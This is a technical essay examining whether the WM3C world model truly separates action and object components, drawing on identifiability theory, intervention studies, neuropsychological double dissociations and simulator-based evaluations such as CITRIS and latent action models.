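The subtraction step works only if the training tasks include the same object with different verbs. Wang and Huang's table of tasks contains 10 verbs and 14 objects, which could form 140 pairs. The 18 training tasks cover 17 of these pairs (12 percent), because the table labels both the push and push-back tasks "push, puck".

Only the door (close, lock and unlock) and the puck (push and sweep) have more than one verb. The door gives two independent comparisons between verbs, and the puck gives one. Even if the proof can combine these comparisons, they give only three equations, enough for a verb component with three numbers. A gripper's position already takes three numbers, and how far it is open takes a fourth. Ten verbs would be enough for nine numbers if all ten occurred with the same object.

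The objects provide slightly more comparisons. Five verbs occur with more than one object: "pick-place" and "open" with three each, and "push", "pull" and "close" with two each. Together they provide seven comparisons, so the object component could have up to seven numbers.

According to Wang and Huang, separate models that each identify one component need relatively few tasks, but a single model that learns all the components together needs many objects with each verb. They estimate that the number of tasks it needs is roughly the product of the component sizes. Their synthetic test, where the model recovered the components well, came much closer to this than the robot experiment did. It included 24 of 27 possible combinations in training, while one model in the robot experiment learned both components from 17 of 140 combinations.

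The same table shows how easily a model could mistake one factor for the other. If all 18 tasks are equally common, the verb carries 3.16 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Most of that is already in the object's name. Twelve tasks have an object that occurs in no other task, so the object settles the verb. Uncertainty remains only for the door, with three equally likely verbs, and the puck, with two "push" tasks and one "sweep":

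remaining uncertainty = (3/18) · 1.58 + (3/18) · 0.92 = 0.42 bits

The object's name therefore supplies 2.74 of the 3.16 bits, or 87 percent. Someone who knew only the object could guess the verb correctly in 15 of the 18 tasks. A component that stored only which object is on the table would look like a good verb component on most measures of verb prediction.

In the two-number example, if the training data contained only "push puck" and "pull mug", u₁ would always be 0 and u₂ would describe everything. The verb and object would always change together, so the data would give no basis for separating them.

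Even with more combinations, the fifth assumption could still fail, because it also requires the word to affect the prediction once the previous state and the motor command are known. If the state includes everything physical, those two already determine where the gripper goes next in the simulator, so the word "push" adds nothing to the prediction of its position. The bracketed differences are then zero, and a matrix of zeros isn't invertible.

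The word can still matter, because the same arrangement of gripper and puck can earn a high reward in one task and a low one in another, and the state has to account for the reward. The word could also help if the state leaves something out, such as the speed of the arm. But then, under the theorem, the verb component would contain whatever the word helps to predict, which may not be the gripper. Wang and Huang ran into a version of this difficulty. They report that a component can be hard to identify in practice when the word has only a small effect, so they added the mutual-information terms.

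The theorem also doesn't include the task embedding that WM3C's decoder uses. With this embedding, the decoder can match the images even if the components leave out whatever stays constant in a task.

Wang and Huang acknowledge that practical tasks may not meet every condition, which is if anything an understatement. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so WM3C's components could still be properly separated. But for the robot model, the evidence for this has to come from the model itself, not the theorem, and the edited images are the most direct evidence available.

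### What a selective edit shows about the decoder

In WM3C's edited images, the verb edit affected the gripper and the object edit affected the object. A small change in the verb component affects pixel n if the derivative ∂Dₙ/∂c_verb is not zero. If no pixel responds to both components, the image divides into two regions, one for each component. With the gripper's pixels listed before the object's, the matrix of derivatives has two filled blocks and zeros everywhere else. The regions can move from frame to frame as the gripper moves.

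Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, call a decoder with this property compositional. They measure how far a decoder departs from this property with the compositional contrast, which multiplies the sizes of each pixel's derivatives with respect to two different components, then sums the products over all pixels and all pairs of components. The contrast is zero only if every pixel responds to at most one component.

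Suppose an image has two pixels, one as bright as v and the other as bright as o. With the tidy code, each pixel responds to one number, so both products are 1 × 0 and the contrast is 0. With the rotated code, each pixel responds to u₁ and u₂ with strength 0.71, so each product is 0.5 and the contrast is 1. Both models have the same reconstruction loss, but a penalty on the contrast is lower for the tidy code.

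Brady and colleagues prove that a model identifies objects under certain conditions. In the real scene, each pixel must depend on at most one object. Each object must also be irreducible, which means that its pixels don't fall into two groups that share no information. The parts of a gripper, for example, share its position. The model must have an invertible encoder, a compositional decoder, and exactly as many latent numbers as the scene has. Then each learned component represents one object, though the order of the components and the encoding within each one are arbitrary. The objects don't have to be statistically independent, and the model needs no labels.

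The proof is essentially a counting argument. Suppose one component rendered pixels of both the gripper and the puck. If it held all the information about those pixels, the other components would have too few numbers to describe the rest of the scene. Some of those pixels would therefore have to depend on a second component too, and the decoder would no longer be compositional.

The word "objects" matters in WM3C's theorem because it covers the gripper as well as the puck. A model with one component for each would therefore satisfy the theorem even if neither component represented an action.

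The condition on size is also a problem. Brady and colleagues trained three existing kinds of model on images of two to four simple shapes, using 16 numbers per component although each shape had only five factors. The components contained some information about objects other than their own, which the decoder presumably did not use when generating the image. WM3C's components are many times larger, so its object component has ample room for a copy of the verb information that no image edit would reveal.

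Real scenes also break the rule that each pixel belongs to one object. Brady and colleagues mention reflections, translucent materials and the edges where one object covers another. Such edges are common when a robot handles objects, because its gripper covers part of almost anything it picks up.

Later work relaxes the rule. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) studies decoders that draw a separate image from each component and add the images together. Two components can then affect the same pixel, but neither changes what the other does to it. An experimenter can check this with four decoded images. If v and o are the original components and v′ and o′ the edited ones, an additive decoder satisfies

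D(v′, o′) − D(v′, o) − D(v, o′) + D(v, o) = 0

In other words, the verb edit makes the same difference to the image whether or not the object has been edited too.

In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) treat separate pixel regions and additive decoders as the two simplest cases of a more general principle, that parts of the same concept interact in more complicated ways than parts of different concepts. For example, moving only the front half of a car destroys the car, but moving the whole car leaves the street intact. They prove that components can be identified even if the decoder also multiplies numbers from different components, provided the interactions within each component are more complicated still. They also warn that when the latent state has more numbers than it needs, a low reconstruction loss doesn't ensure even an invertible match between the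 state and the scene. They therefore add penalties to their model for unnecessary latent information and for pixels that draw on several components.

Even the relaxed versions suit objects better than verbs. "Push" describes how the gripper and the puck affect each other, rather than occupying its own region of the image. *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory closer to this. Someone who has seen a chicken eat rice can imagine a peacock doing so without ever having seen it, because both birds have beaks and the way a beak picks up rice carries over. Under the theory, a new combination is possible if every low-level interaction in it has occurred somewhere in training, even if in different examples. The paper also gives conditions under which a model can recover these hidden parts from images paired with text.

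For the robot, this would mean that a model can predict a pushed mug if it has seen how a gripper presses against similar surfaces. But several of their conditions resemble Wang and Huang's, including a smooth, invertible relation between the hidden variables and the image. Their theory makes it more plausible that a model could learn verbs in principle, but it doesn't show that WM3C has done so.

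### Why the decoder doesn't vouch for the rest of the model

An edited picture is computed as D(v, c_object). The encoder supplies v and c_object, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they are correct. A decoder can draw "pushed mug" correctly from the right components even if the encoder produces the wrong ones when shown a real pushed mug.

Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) proved in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* that an additive decoder that has learned every object correctly also draws unfamiliar combinations correctly. But ordinary training does not make the encoder reverse this process for those combinations, because the encoder never sees them. The researchers also found this gap between decoder and encoder in experiments.

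They tested this with images of two simple shapes that never overlapped, and left many combinations of shapes and positions out of training. They then measured how well each learned component predicted the properties of its shape, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A standard model scored 0.99 on familiar combinations and 0.81 on new ones. Making the decoder additive raised the second score only to 0.83. Also training the encoder on images generated by the decoder raised it to 0.92. In this training, the model combined components from two images, decoded the result, encoded it again, and was penalized if it didn't recover the original components. Removing a source of randomness from the encoder then raised the score to 0.94.

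The gap can be far larger. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, trained encoders on realistic synthetic images of animals against various backgrounds, then tested them on animal-background pairs missing from training. Two encoders trained with labels got almost everything right on familiar pairs and almost nothing right on new ones. A third, trained together with a decoder that discouraged each pixel from drawing on several components, scored 99.9 percent on familiar pairs and 7.9 percent on new ones.

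The same kind of model scored 99.9 percent on unfamiliar pairs of animals that never overlapped. Encoders first trained on large collections of other images did much better on new backgrounds. So an encoder can fail almost completely on new combinations even when the decoder's components are reasonably well separated, though it doesn't have to.

Brady and colleagues show mathematically that a designer can make a decoder additive by setting certain derivatives to zero, and that this rule is the same for every scene. The matching rule for an encoder depends on the shape of the set of possible images, which is unknown for combinations missing from the data. WM3C was trained on 12 percent of its verb–object pairs, and its gripper often overlaps the object, so it is risky to infer anything about its encoder from its decoder.

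The formula doesn't include the transition model T, so replacing T with a version that ignores the verb component would not change any edited picture of the present frame.

Separate pixel regions would be the wrong result a few frames later, because a pushed puck and a pulled puck end up in different places. If the verb component holds the verb, changing it should leave the puck unchanged in the present frame but change its position in later frames.

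## When the edit itself misleads

An image decoded from an edited latent state is good evidence about the model only if that state is reasonably similar to the states the model produces from real frames. Otherwise, the image may mainly show how the decoder handles strange input. The gripper that vanished from WM3C's pictures may be an example of this. A decoder can also draw a familiar scene that doesn't show a real change in the latent state.

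### How two valid states make an invalid one

Even a swap can give an off-distribution state, because two natural values may not fit together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this with a circle. Suppose a latent state has two numbers, and the real states fill a disc of radius r. Take two states on the edge of the disc, measured from its centre, and copy the first number of the source into the target:

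source = (r, 0)

target = (0, r)

edited = (r, r)

The edited state lies √(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r from the centre, about 41 percent further out than any real state, although each of its two coordinates is within the normal range.

If the real states in this example cover the disc evenly, only about 9 percent of random swaps land outside it. But if they lie only on the rim, almost every swap misses the rim, because the two numbers then have to fit each other exactly.

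Grant and colleagues also prove that every swap between states in a set produces another state in the set only if the set contains every combination of the values that occur in it. The same argument applies to whole components, so swapping c_verb is always safe only if every value of c_verb occurs with every value of c_object. WM3C was trained on 17 of 140 verb–object pairs, so a swap between two of its tasks will usually create a pair that was not in its training data.

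An edit can produce a physically impossible state even when the action and object are a familiar pair. Suppose c_object comes from a frame in which the arm has lifted a mug, and c_verb comes from a frame in which the gripper is on the far side of the table. If c_verb encodes the gripper's position, the edited state describes a mug in midair with the gripper across the table.

### How far common edits stray

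Grant and colleagues measured this problem in Llama language models, using three common methods:

- *Mean-difference patching* takes the average state under each of two conditions and adds the difference to a state, to move it from one condition to the other.
- A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that describes each state with a small number of active features and then rebuilds the state from them. The edit here was simply to replace the state with its rebuilt version.
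- *Distributed alignment search* looks for directions in the latent space that hold a chosen variable, then swaps the values along those directions between two inputs.

Grant and colleagues compared edited and natural states using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must travel to form the other. Their baseline was the distance between two sets of natural states. All three methods produced states that were farther than this from the natural ones, including the sparse autoencoder, which was only meant to reproduce its input. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid. They did not test world models, but the circle argument applies to any network.

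### Harmless and harmful departures

Some departures have no effect. If the next layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and the edit adds a change v for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh

and nothing downstream changes. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a number, replacing 3 with 7 can create a combination that never occurs naturally without affecting the output. Whether a departure does harm depends on the claim. A change that leaves the final output alone can still mislead someone who is studying the layers in between.

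The harmful departures activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive for natural inputs but become active after an edit and influence the output. In their small artificial example, a state of four numbers feeds three units, each of which outputs zero unless its total input is positive. The network adds the three outputs and assigns the state to class A if the sum is positive. Each class, A and B, has two natural states. The experimenter adds the mean difference between the classes to each B state to try to turn it into an A.

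| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, version 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, version 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, either version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited B, version 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited B, version 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Judging by the sums, the edit works both times, but for version 1 the whole sum comes from unit 3, which no natural state activates. The edit therefore flips the answer without changing anything the network normally uses to recognise an A. When Grant and colleagues moved the edited state to the closest mixture of natural A states, the flip disappeared.

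The example also shows why an average can be a bad replacement value. The average of the two natural A states produces zero in all three units, so the network doesn't assign it to class A.

An edit can also do damage that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the example with a third class, C, and an extra number representing context. After the edit to version 1, the network switches to class C once the context number exceeds 0.75, whereas with natural states it never switches below 1. Testing only low context numbers would miss this difference. A world-model edit could likewise seem harmless in one scene and distort another, which is a reason to repeat each edit in many scenes.

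### Keeping edits close to real states

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce the problem with a counterfactual-latent loss. For each edit, they average natural states that already have the combination of values the edit should produce, then penalise the edited state for its distance from that average. The model stays fixed, and the penalty only influences which directions distributed alignment search chooses for its swaps.

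A small weight on the penalty kept edits to a Llama model closer to natural states without lowering the share of swaps that gave the predicted answer. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. The success rate was already 99.7 percent without the penalty, so it had little room to improve.

The penalty made more difference on unfamiliar data. Grant and colleagues found directions using one group of classes and tested them on another. The directions found with the penalty worked better. Across 30 training runs, the distance from natural states accounted for 73 percent of the variation in success on the unfamiliar group.

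They warn that staying closer to natural states doesn't rule out hidden pathways. The penalty's target is also an average, so it may fail in the same way as the average A state.

WM3C's components are fixed in advance, so there are no directions to search for, but an experimenter could still use the same comparison. After editing a state to mean "push mug", they would measure its distance from the states that the encoder produces for real frames of a mug being pushed. A large distance could mean that the edit is misleading, but it could also come from an encoder error, since the encoder never saw that combination in training.

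### What the decoder does with an unfamiliar state

The reconstruction loss covers only images decoded from states inferred from real frames, so training doesn't determine what the decoder should produce from a state far from these. It might leave out the gripper or blur the whole scene, and neither would reveal much about what the edited component normally does.

*Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* (Leeb, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) describes a different cause of hidden changes. It studies variational autoencoders, networks whose encoder assigns each image a small range of possible codes instead of a single one. The decoder has to produce the same image from every code in that range, so it learns to ignore small differences between codes. When an edit moves a code outside the region where codes of real images lie, decoding it and encoding the result again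 tends to bring it back to that region. The returned code may differ from the original in numbers that the experimenter did not edit.

WM3C's decoder also learns from randomly sampled states, so it may have a similar tendency. Suppose c_verb does hold the verb, and the experimenter inserts "push" next to a mug, which appeared only in a pulling task during training. The decoder might draw the mug being pulled, as in training, which would make c_verb seem to have no effect. Or it might replace the mug with a puck being pushed, which would make c_verb seem to contain the object.

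Leeb and colleagues measure such effects by re-encoding the decoded image. Let z be the original code and z′ the same code with a new value for number j. With E for the encoder and D for the decoder, the response of number k is

M_jk² = ½ · average of | E_k(D(z′)) − E_k(D(z)) |²

If M_jj is close to 0, the encoder cannot detect the edit in the image. If it is close to 1, the encoder recovers the new value almost completely. A large M_jk for a different number k means editing j also changed k. One could calculate the same quantity for whole components.

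WM3C's encoder receives the words and the previous latent state along with the image, so it could recover the old verb from them whatever the edited picture shows. A separate classifier that receives only the picture would avoid this, though it may also make mistakes on strange images.

### Why swaps are usually safer than blanks

There is no natural state for a blanking edit to reproduce. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) measured how much this matters in BERT, a language model. Its test sentences included ones like "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the missing verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". Each edit was meant to change or remove the information that "boy" is singular without affecting the information that "keys" is plural.

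They scored each edit with probes trained on separate data, in which the two nouns' numbers were unrelated. *Completeness* measures how fully the edit changed its target. Their *selectivity* measures only how well it preserved the other property. An edit that does nothing scores perfectly on selectivity and zero on completeness, so they combine the two into *reliability*, a harmonic mean that is low if either score is low. The table gives the scores for the model's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

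| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Writes in the other value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Three gradient-based methods | Write in the other value | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the value | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the value | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Comparing AlterRep with INLP is most informative because both used the same classifiers to find the information. INLP deletes the information the classifiers detect, while AlterRep pushes it toward the opposite value. Canby and colleagues suggest that deletion scores badly because every noun is either singular or plural. Their probes were never trained on a noun that was neither, so some of the low score may come from the probes rather than the edit.

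AlterRep calculates its new value rather than copying one from another example, so it is only indirect evidence for swaps, though it still supports the view that an edit should insert a definite value. For WM3C, the safest swaps would be among the three door tasks, because they never create an unfamiliar pair. The gripper should also be in a similar place in both frames. A swap that puts "push" next to the mug is more interesting but riskier, and if the picture comes out wrong, it is hard to tell whether the component or the decoder caused the error.

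### Do two selective effects mean two modules?

The model may not have separate modules for actions and objects even if the edits create no strange states, the verb edit changes only the arm, and the object edit changes only the object. Neuropsychologists have argued for decades about whether similar evidence from brain injuries implies separate modules, and Davies reviews the debate in *Double Dissociation* (2010).

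In 1955, Hans-Lukas Teuber discussed injuries to the temporal lobes that make it harder to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. This could mean that the temporal lobes specialise in vision, or only that vision is more easily disturbed. Teuber argued that a patient with an injury elsewhere and the opposite problem would be much better evidence of specialisation. Researchers call this pattern a double dissociation.

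Two patients with memory problems are a well-known example. The patient HM could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. The patient KF struggled to repeat even two digits but learned new material normally. KF's case was very hard to explain under the leading theory at the time, in which information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory.

But a network can produce a double dissociation without a separate module for each task. David Plaut showed this in 1995 with a network that converted written words into meanings. Signals went from letter units through a hidden layer to meaning units, and a loop of "clean-up" units then refined the result. Removing 20 percent of the connections from the letter units to the hidden layer mostly impaired the network's reading of abstract words. Removing 70 percent of the connections from the meaning units to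 the clean-up units impaired its reading of concrete words more.

Both sets of connections helped process both kinds of word. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they relied more on the clean-up loop and could better withstand a poor first approximation. A world model could similarly handle coarse layout mostly in one component and fine detail mostly in another. Damaging the fine-detail component might then erase a small gripper but leave a large drawer recognisable.

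Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, repeated the experiment with a simpler network that had no hidden layer. They trained 10 networks, made 10 copies of each, and removed random connections from every copy. When they damaged the connections from spelling to meaning, most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Random damage of the same size, in the same set of connections, therefore produced both halves of a double dissociation. These differences were a matter of degree, less clear-cut than a gripper disappearing completely, but they show that a few selected cases can mislead.

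Bullinaria replies to Plaut in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) that they disagree mostly about the word "module". The two damaged places in Plaut's network did contribute differently to the two kinds of word, whether or not they are called modules. Bullinaria also warns that a single unit can act as a module in a small network, and that many apparent double dissociations disappear when the network has more units. Bullinaria did produce one in a network with 100 hidden units, but only by carefully balancing how often items occurred in training against how regular they were. WM3C's components contain hundreds of numbers, so accidents of this kind are less likely.

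In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), Chater describes one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. A small chemical difference is enough to explain both allergies, so it would be wrong to infer two digestive systems. In principle, two tasks could likewise share almost all of their machinery and still produce an extreme double dissociation.

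Dissociations are still useful. Chater points out that even a single one is informative if a whole class of theories can't reproduce it. Davies argues that researchers should treat modules as one possible explanation and ask whether they are the best one. KF's memory counted heavily against the leading theory, though it did not prove that there were two modules. WM3C's pictures similarly narrow the options, but several explanations remain.

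One of those explanations comes from an example by Tim Shallice, which Davies also discusses. Two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field form a double dissociation, since each can see where the other can't. But their injuries affect different places in one continuous map rather than two modules. In a picture of a robot, the gripper is often above the object, so a model that stored the upper part of the image in one component and the lower part in the other could produce edits much like WM3C's. To test this, the experimenter could choose frames in which the gripper is beside the object or below its top edge, and check whether the verb edit still removes only the gripper.

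The comparison with brain injury is also only partly reassuring. Cognitive neuropsychologists usually assume that damage can remove components of the mind but can't add new ones. This assumption fails for artificial networks, because an edit can activate hidden pathways through units that natural inputs leave silent. But an experimenter can undo an edit exactly, unlike an injury, and try thousands of others on the same model.

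### Comparing each edit with others of equal size

Karl Lashley's experiments on rats, which Davies describes, suggest a control. Lashley reported in 1930 that rats lost the ability to discriminate brightness only after injury to one visual area, but lost the habit of running a maze after losing that area or any other of equal size. Someone who had damaged only the visual area might have concluded that it stored the maze habit.

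The table below applies this control to three imaginary world models, using invented numbers. Each number is the percentage of edited scenes in which the action or the object changed. For each model, the two rows under "After the edit" form a two-by-two table of component edited by factor changed. The random edits change values anywhere in the latent state and move the state as far as the component edits do.

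| Model | Component edited | After the edit: action changed | After the edit: object changed | After a random edit: action changed | After a random edit: object changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | Verb | 90 | 5 | 30 | 28 |
| Selective | Object | 6 | 85 | 30 | 28 |
| Leaking | Verb | 88 | 61 | 32 | 30 |
| Leaking | Object | 9 | 90 | 32 | 30 |
| Undivided | Verb | 40 | 15 | 41 | 14 |
| Undivided | Object | 55 | 80 | 54 | 82 |

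In the selective model, each edit mostly changes its own factor, and random edits have quite different effects. In the leaking model, the verb edit often changes the object as well. Either the verb component contains information about the object, or the decoder is replacing unfamiliar combinations with familiar ones.

The undivided model's results are the most misleading. In both of its rows, the edit has its larger effect on the factor the designer intended, but random edits have almost the same effects. The action is easier to disturb, so a small edit affects it first. The object edit happened to be larger, and large edits affect the object most.

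Canby and colleagues' reliability score would not reveal the problem. If we treat the percentages as probabilities, the verb edit has a completeness of 0.88 and a selectivity of 0.39 in the leaking model, compared with 0.40 and 0.85 in the undivided model. Its reliability is 0.54 in both.

Reading down the columns does reveal it, because in the undivided model the object edit changes the action more often (55 percent) than the verb edit does (40 percent). Shallice likewise recommended comparing two patients on the same task, as well as two tasks in the same patient. If each patient does better than the other on one of the tasks, different amounts of damage to a single shared resource can't explain the result.

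The pictures in the WM3C paper pass this test because each edit changed something that the other left intact, so a difference in the size of the edits can't explain both results. That difference could still explain why the gripper is missing, and only random edits could rule that out.

Such a control should overwrite as many entries as the verb edit and move the latent state equally far, because one edit may move the state much further than another that overwrites the same number of entries. Ideally, the control should also leave the state equally far from the nearest real one. Each of WM3C's components is half of the latent state, so a random edit would overwrite half of the entries, drawn from both components. One random edit wouldn't be enough, because the effects varied so much between Malharin and colleagues' damaged networks. A few hundred would give a range of effects, and the effect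 of the verb edit should fall clearly outside it.

The table already includes a wrong-component control. Its object row shows what happens to the action when the experimenter edits the component that should not contain it. For swaps, a sham edit is also useful. It takes c_verb from another frame with the same verb and nearly the same gripper position, so the picture should hardly change. If the gripper vanishes anyway, the swapping procedure itself is damaging the image, and the other swaps are not good evidence about the verb.

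## Tests in which the true factors are known

Instead of editing the model, an experimenter using a simulator can change one thing in the simulated world, such as the colour of a puck, and see which part of the latent state changes. The simulator also records the true position of every object, so the experimenter can check the model against it.

Let G be the simulator's renderer, which turns the true factors of a scene into a frame, and let E_verb and E_object be the parts of the encoder's output that fill the two components. If the experimenter replaces a puck with a mug and keeps everything else the same, a model that separates the factors should satisfy

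E_verb( G(verb, puck) ) = E_verb( G(verb, mug) )

E_object( G(verb, puck) ) ≠ E_object( G(verb, mug) )

This comparison uses only the encoder, which tests based on edited pictures don't examine. Both frames are genuine renderings, which avoids most problems with off-distribution states. But the comparison can't show whether the rest of the model uses the components.

### Matching learned components to true ones

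Wang and Huang tested WM3C against known factors using synthetic data instead of robot images. They built a process whose state has six numbers, divided into three components of two. Small neural networks determine how the state changes and what the model observes. Each component responds to its own "word", which can be any of three arbitrary tokens, so there are 27 possible combinations of words. Wang and Huang trained WM3C on 24 of these combinations and kept the other three for testing.

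They then compared each of the three learned components with each of the three true ones, using a regression that can fit curved relationships. A curved fit is appropriate because, under their theorem, even a perfectly recovered component can encode the true values differently. R², the share of the variance that the regression explains, was above 0.9 for matching pairs and about 0.1 for the others.

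The table gives the R² for predicting a true factor from a learned component. The earlier two-number example, with the verb in one number and the object in the other, shows why both kinds of entry matter.

| Learned code | Its own factor | The other factor |
|---|---|---|
| Separated | 1 | 0 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whole scene copied into each component | 1 | 1 |
| Separated, but the data contain only "push puck" and "pull mug" | 1 | 1 |

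In the third row, each component predicts its own factor perfectly, and only the second column shows that the factors are not separated. The last row has the same numbers, even though its code does separate the factors. The verb predicts the object in those data, so any component that encodes one will also predict the other.

The scores of about 0.1 in WM3C's matrix could therefore come from a small leak between the learned components, or from correlation between the true components, since each depends on the whole previous state. Scoring the model on data in which the factors vary independently would separate the two explanations. Either way, 0.1 is low enough to rule out a badly mixed code.

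Wang and Huang also ran the model on the three held-out combinations without new observations and compared the predicted states with the true ones over time. WM3C's predictions stayed closer to the true states than those of the other methods, including DreamerV3. This is good evidence because it tests the transition model on unfamiliar combinations and doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of an image.

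But success here is weak evidence about the robot model, because Wang and Huang generated the data to satisfy their theorem. Each word takes three values, exactly as many as a two-number component needs, and the model saw most of the combinations, unlike in the robot tasks. They also passed the words through embedding layers of different sizes to make sure the words affected the process differently, which nobody can arrange for "push" and "pull" in a physics simulator.

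The artificial test also starts with a list of the numbers that each word controls, whereas the robot tasks have no such list for "push". Writing one would require deciding in advance what a verb is.

A partial matrix for the robot would still be possible, because Meta-World is a simulator and provides the positions of the gripper and the object. An experimenter could measure how well each component predicts the gripper's position and how far it is open, and the object's position and identity. If c_verb predicted the gripper's position almost perfectly and distinguished pushes from pulls only when the gripper was in different places, it would be a gripper component. Wang and Huang report a matrix only for the artificial data.

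### Changing the scenery while the movement stays the same

Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, tested encoders by changing what their input images show. Their models receive no words, and each infers a latent action, a code computed from two video frames that the model uses to get from the first to the second. The code should stay the same if the agent makes the same movement against a different background.

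The tests used four simulated bodies (a hopper, a cheetah, a walker and a humanoid) that move in front of unrelated natural videos. This is a hard setting for a latent action model. LAPO, for example, learns by predicting the pixels of the later frame, so encoding any change between the frames helps its predictions, including changes in the background video. LAOM instead predicts learned features of the later frame, and MaskLAM reconstructs only the pixels that belong to the agent.

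Xie and colleagues' own model, Agent-State LAM, first condenses each frame into a short vector, which is trained to match its own frame better than nearby frames of the same video. The background and the agent's colour look much the same in all these frames, so the vector has to capture the agent's pose to distinguish them.

To measure the influence of the moving background, Xie and colleagues edited the second frame of each pair in two ways. In one version they froze the background, by copying its pixels from the first frame. In the other they froze the agent. They measured how far each edit moved the latent action and computed

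background's share = d_background / (d_background + d_agent)

Averaged over the four bodies, the share was 0.76 for LAPO, 0.40 for LAOM and 0.09 for Agent-State LAM. A share of 0.76 means freezing the background moved the code about three times as far as freezing the agent did.

These frames are cut-and-paste images, and some contain a still patch next to moving scenery. An encoder may react to the mismatch, much as a decoder may react to an impossible latent state. Xie and colleagues therefore ran a second set of tests without pasting. The simulator rendered the same recorded movements again with the same camera path but a different background video, then a third time with that new video and an agent of a different colour.

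The tests measured how far the model's code for a single frame moved, as a percentage of the distance between the codes of random frames from different recordings. They also checked whether the code still identified the agent's pose. Each frame was matched to the frame with the closest code in other recordings with new backgrounds. A match counted as correct if its pose was among the 1 percent most similar, so guessing would succeed 1 percent of the time.

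| Model | Background's share of the response to motion | Change with a new background video | Change with a new agent colour | Correct pose found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 0.76 | 81% | 2% | 18% |
| LAOM | 0.40 | 20% | 15% | 40% |
| MaskLAM | 0.19 | 13% | 9% | 49% |
| Agent-State LAM | 0.09 | 4% | 1% | 63% |

LAPO's code depends so heavily on the background that the agent hardly affects it, whatever the agent's colour. A test of the agent's colour alone would therefore have ranked LAPO second, well ahead of LAOM. Xie and colleagues confirmed the dependence on the background with a linear probe, which recovered from the code 79 percent of the variation in how the background changed behind the hopper, and between 40 and 52 percent behind the other bodies.

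A component that never changes will pass any test of what it should ignore. If repainting the mug leaves c_verb unchanged, that is evidence of separation only if c_verb does change when the robot pulls instead of pushing. For Xie and colleagues' models, the pose test checks whether a component changes when it should.

The pose test isn't quite fair to LAPO and MaskLAM. Neither has a code for a single frame, so Xie and colleagues gave them the same frame twice. A perfect latent action would then always mean "nothing moved", so it would fail to identify the pose. The background's share avoids this problem because it is measured on pairs of different frames, and LAPO does worst on that measure too.

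The tests also show that making a component small doesn't determine what goes into it. When Xie and colleagues kept the short vector but removed the training that compares nearby frames, the model found the right pose for the hopper only 10 percent of the time. The full model found it 67 percent of the time, and LAOM, which has no short vector, found it 32 percent of the time. WM3C's sparsity penalty doesn't determine what goes into a component either.

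These tests measure whether a code separates an agent from its scenery, not whether it separates verbs from objects, because the four bodies don't handle anything. A component that held only the pose of WM3C's gripper would pass all of them. To test for a verb, the experimenter would have to render different movements as well as different scenery, and check that the component responds to the right differences between movements.

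### Recombining the factors of two images

Simulators can also improve the swap edit, because they can render the image a swap should produce. Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022) built a test around this idea in *CITRIS*.

CITRIS learns from image sequences in which interventions from outside the usual dynamics occasionally change some factors. The training data include a record of which factors were changed at each step, but not their new values. Each latent component has its own transition model, which receives only the record for its own factor, much as each of WM3C's transition models receives only its own word. Lippe and colleagues show that if interventions only ever change two factors together, or never change either, then in some cases no method can distinguish the two using such data.

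Their main data set consists of rendered objects under a spotlight. The factors are the object's position, rotation and shape, the spotlight's direction, and the colours of the object, background and spotlight. The test, which they call triplet evaluation, goes as follows:

1. Take two test images and choose at random which factors to take from each, for example the shape and the spotlight's direction from the first image and everything else from the second.
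2. Have the simulator render the true combination.
3. Encode the two images separately, put together the matching components, and decode the result.
4. Give the decoded picture to a reader, a separate network trained on labelled images to name the factors, and compare its answers with the true values.

The reader is needed because pixel differences don't show which factor is wrong. A picture of a teapot facing the wrong way may differ from the correct picture in only a few pixels. Lippe and colleagues express the errors on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the error that random factors would give.

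| Model | Teapots only | Seven shapes |
|---|---|---|
| SlowVAE | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| iVAE* (better of two sizes for teapots) | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| CITRIS-VAE | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| CITRIS-NF | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| The reader's own error | 0.02 | 0.05 |

SlowVAE and iVAE* are earlier methods for separating factors. CITRIS-VAE learns to encode images and separate factors at the same time. CITRIS-NF starts from the codes of a trained autoencoder and learns an invertible recoding that separates the factors. CITRIS-NF's errors are close to the reader's own, so the test could hardly detect any further improvement.

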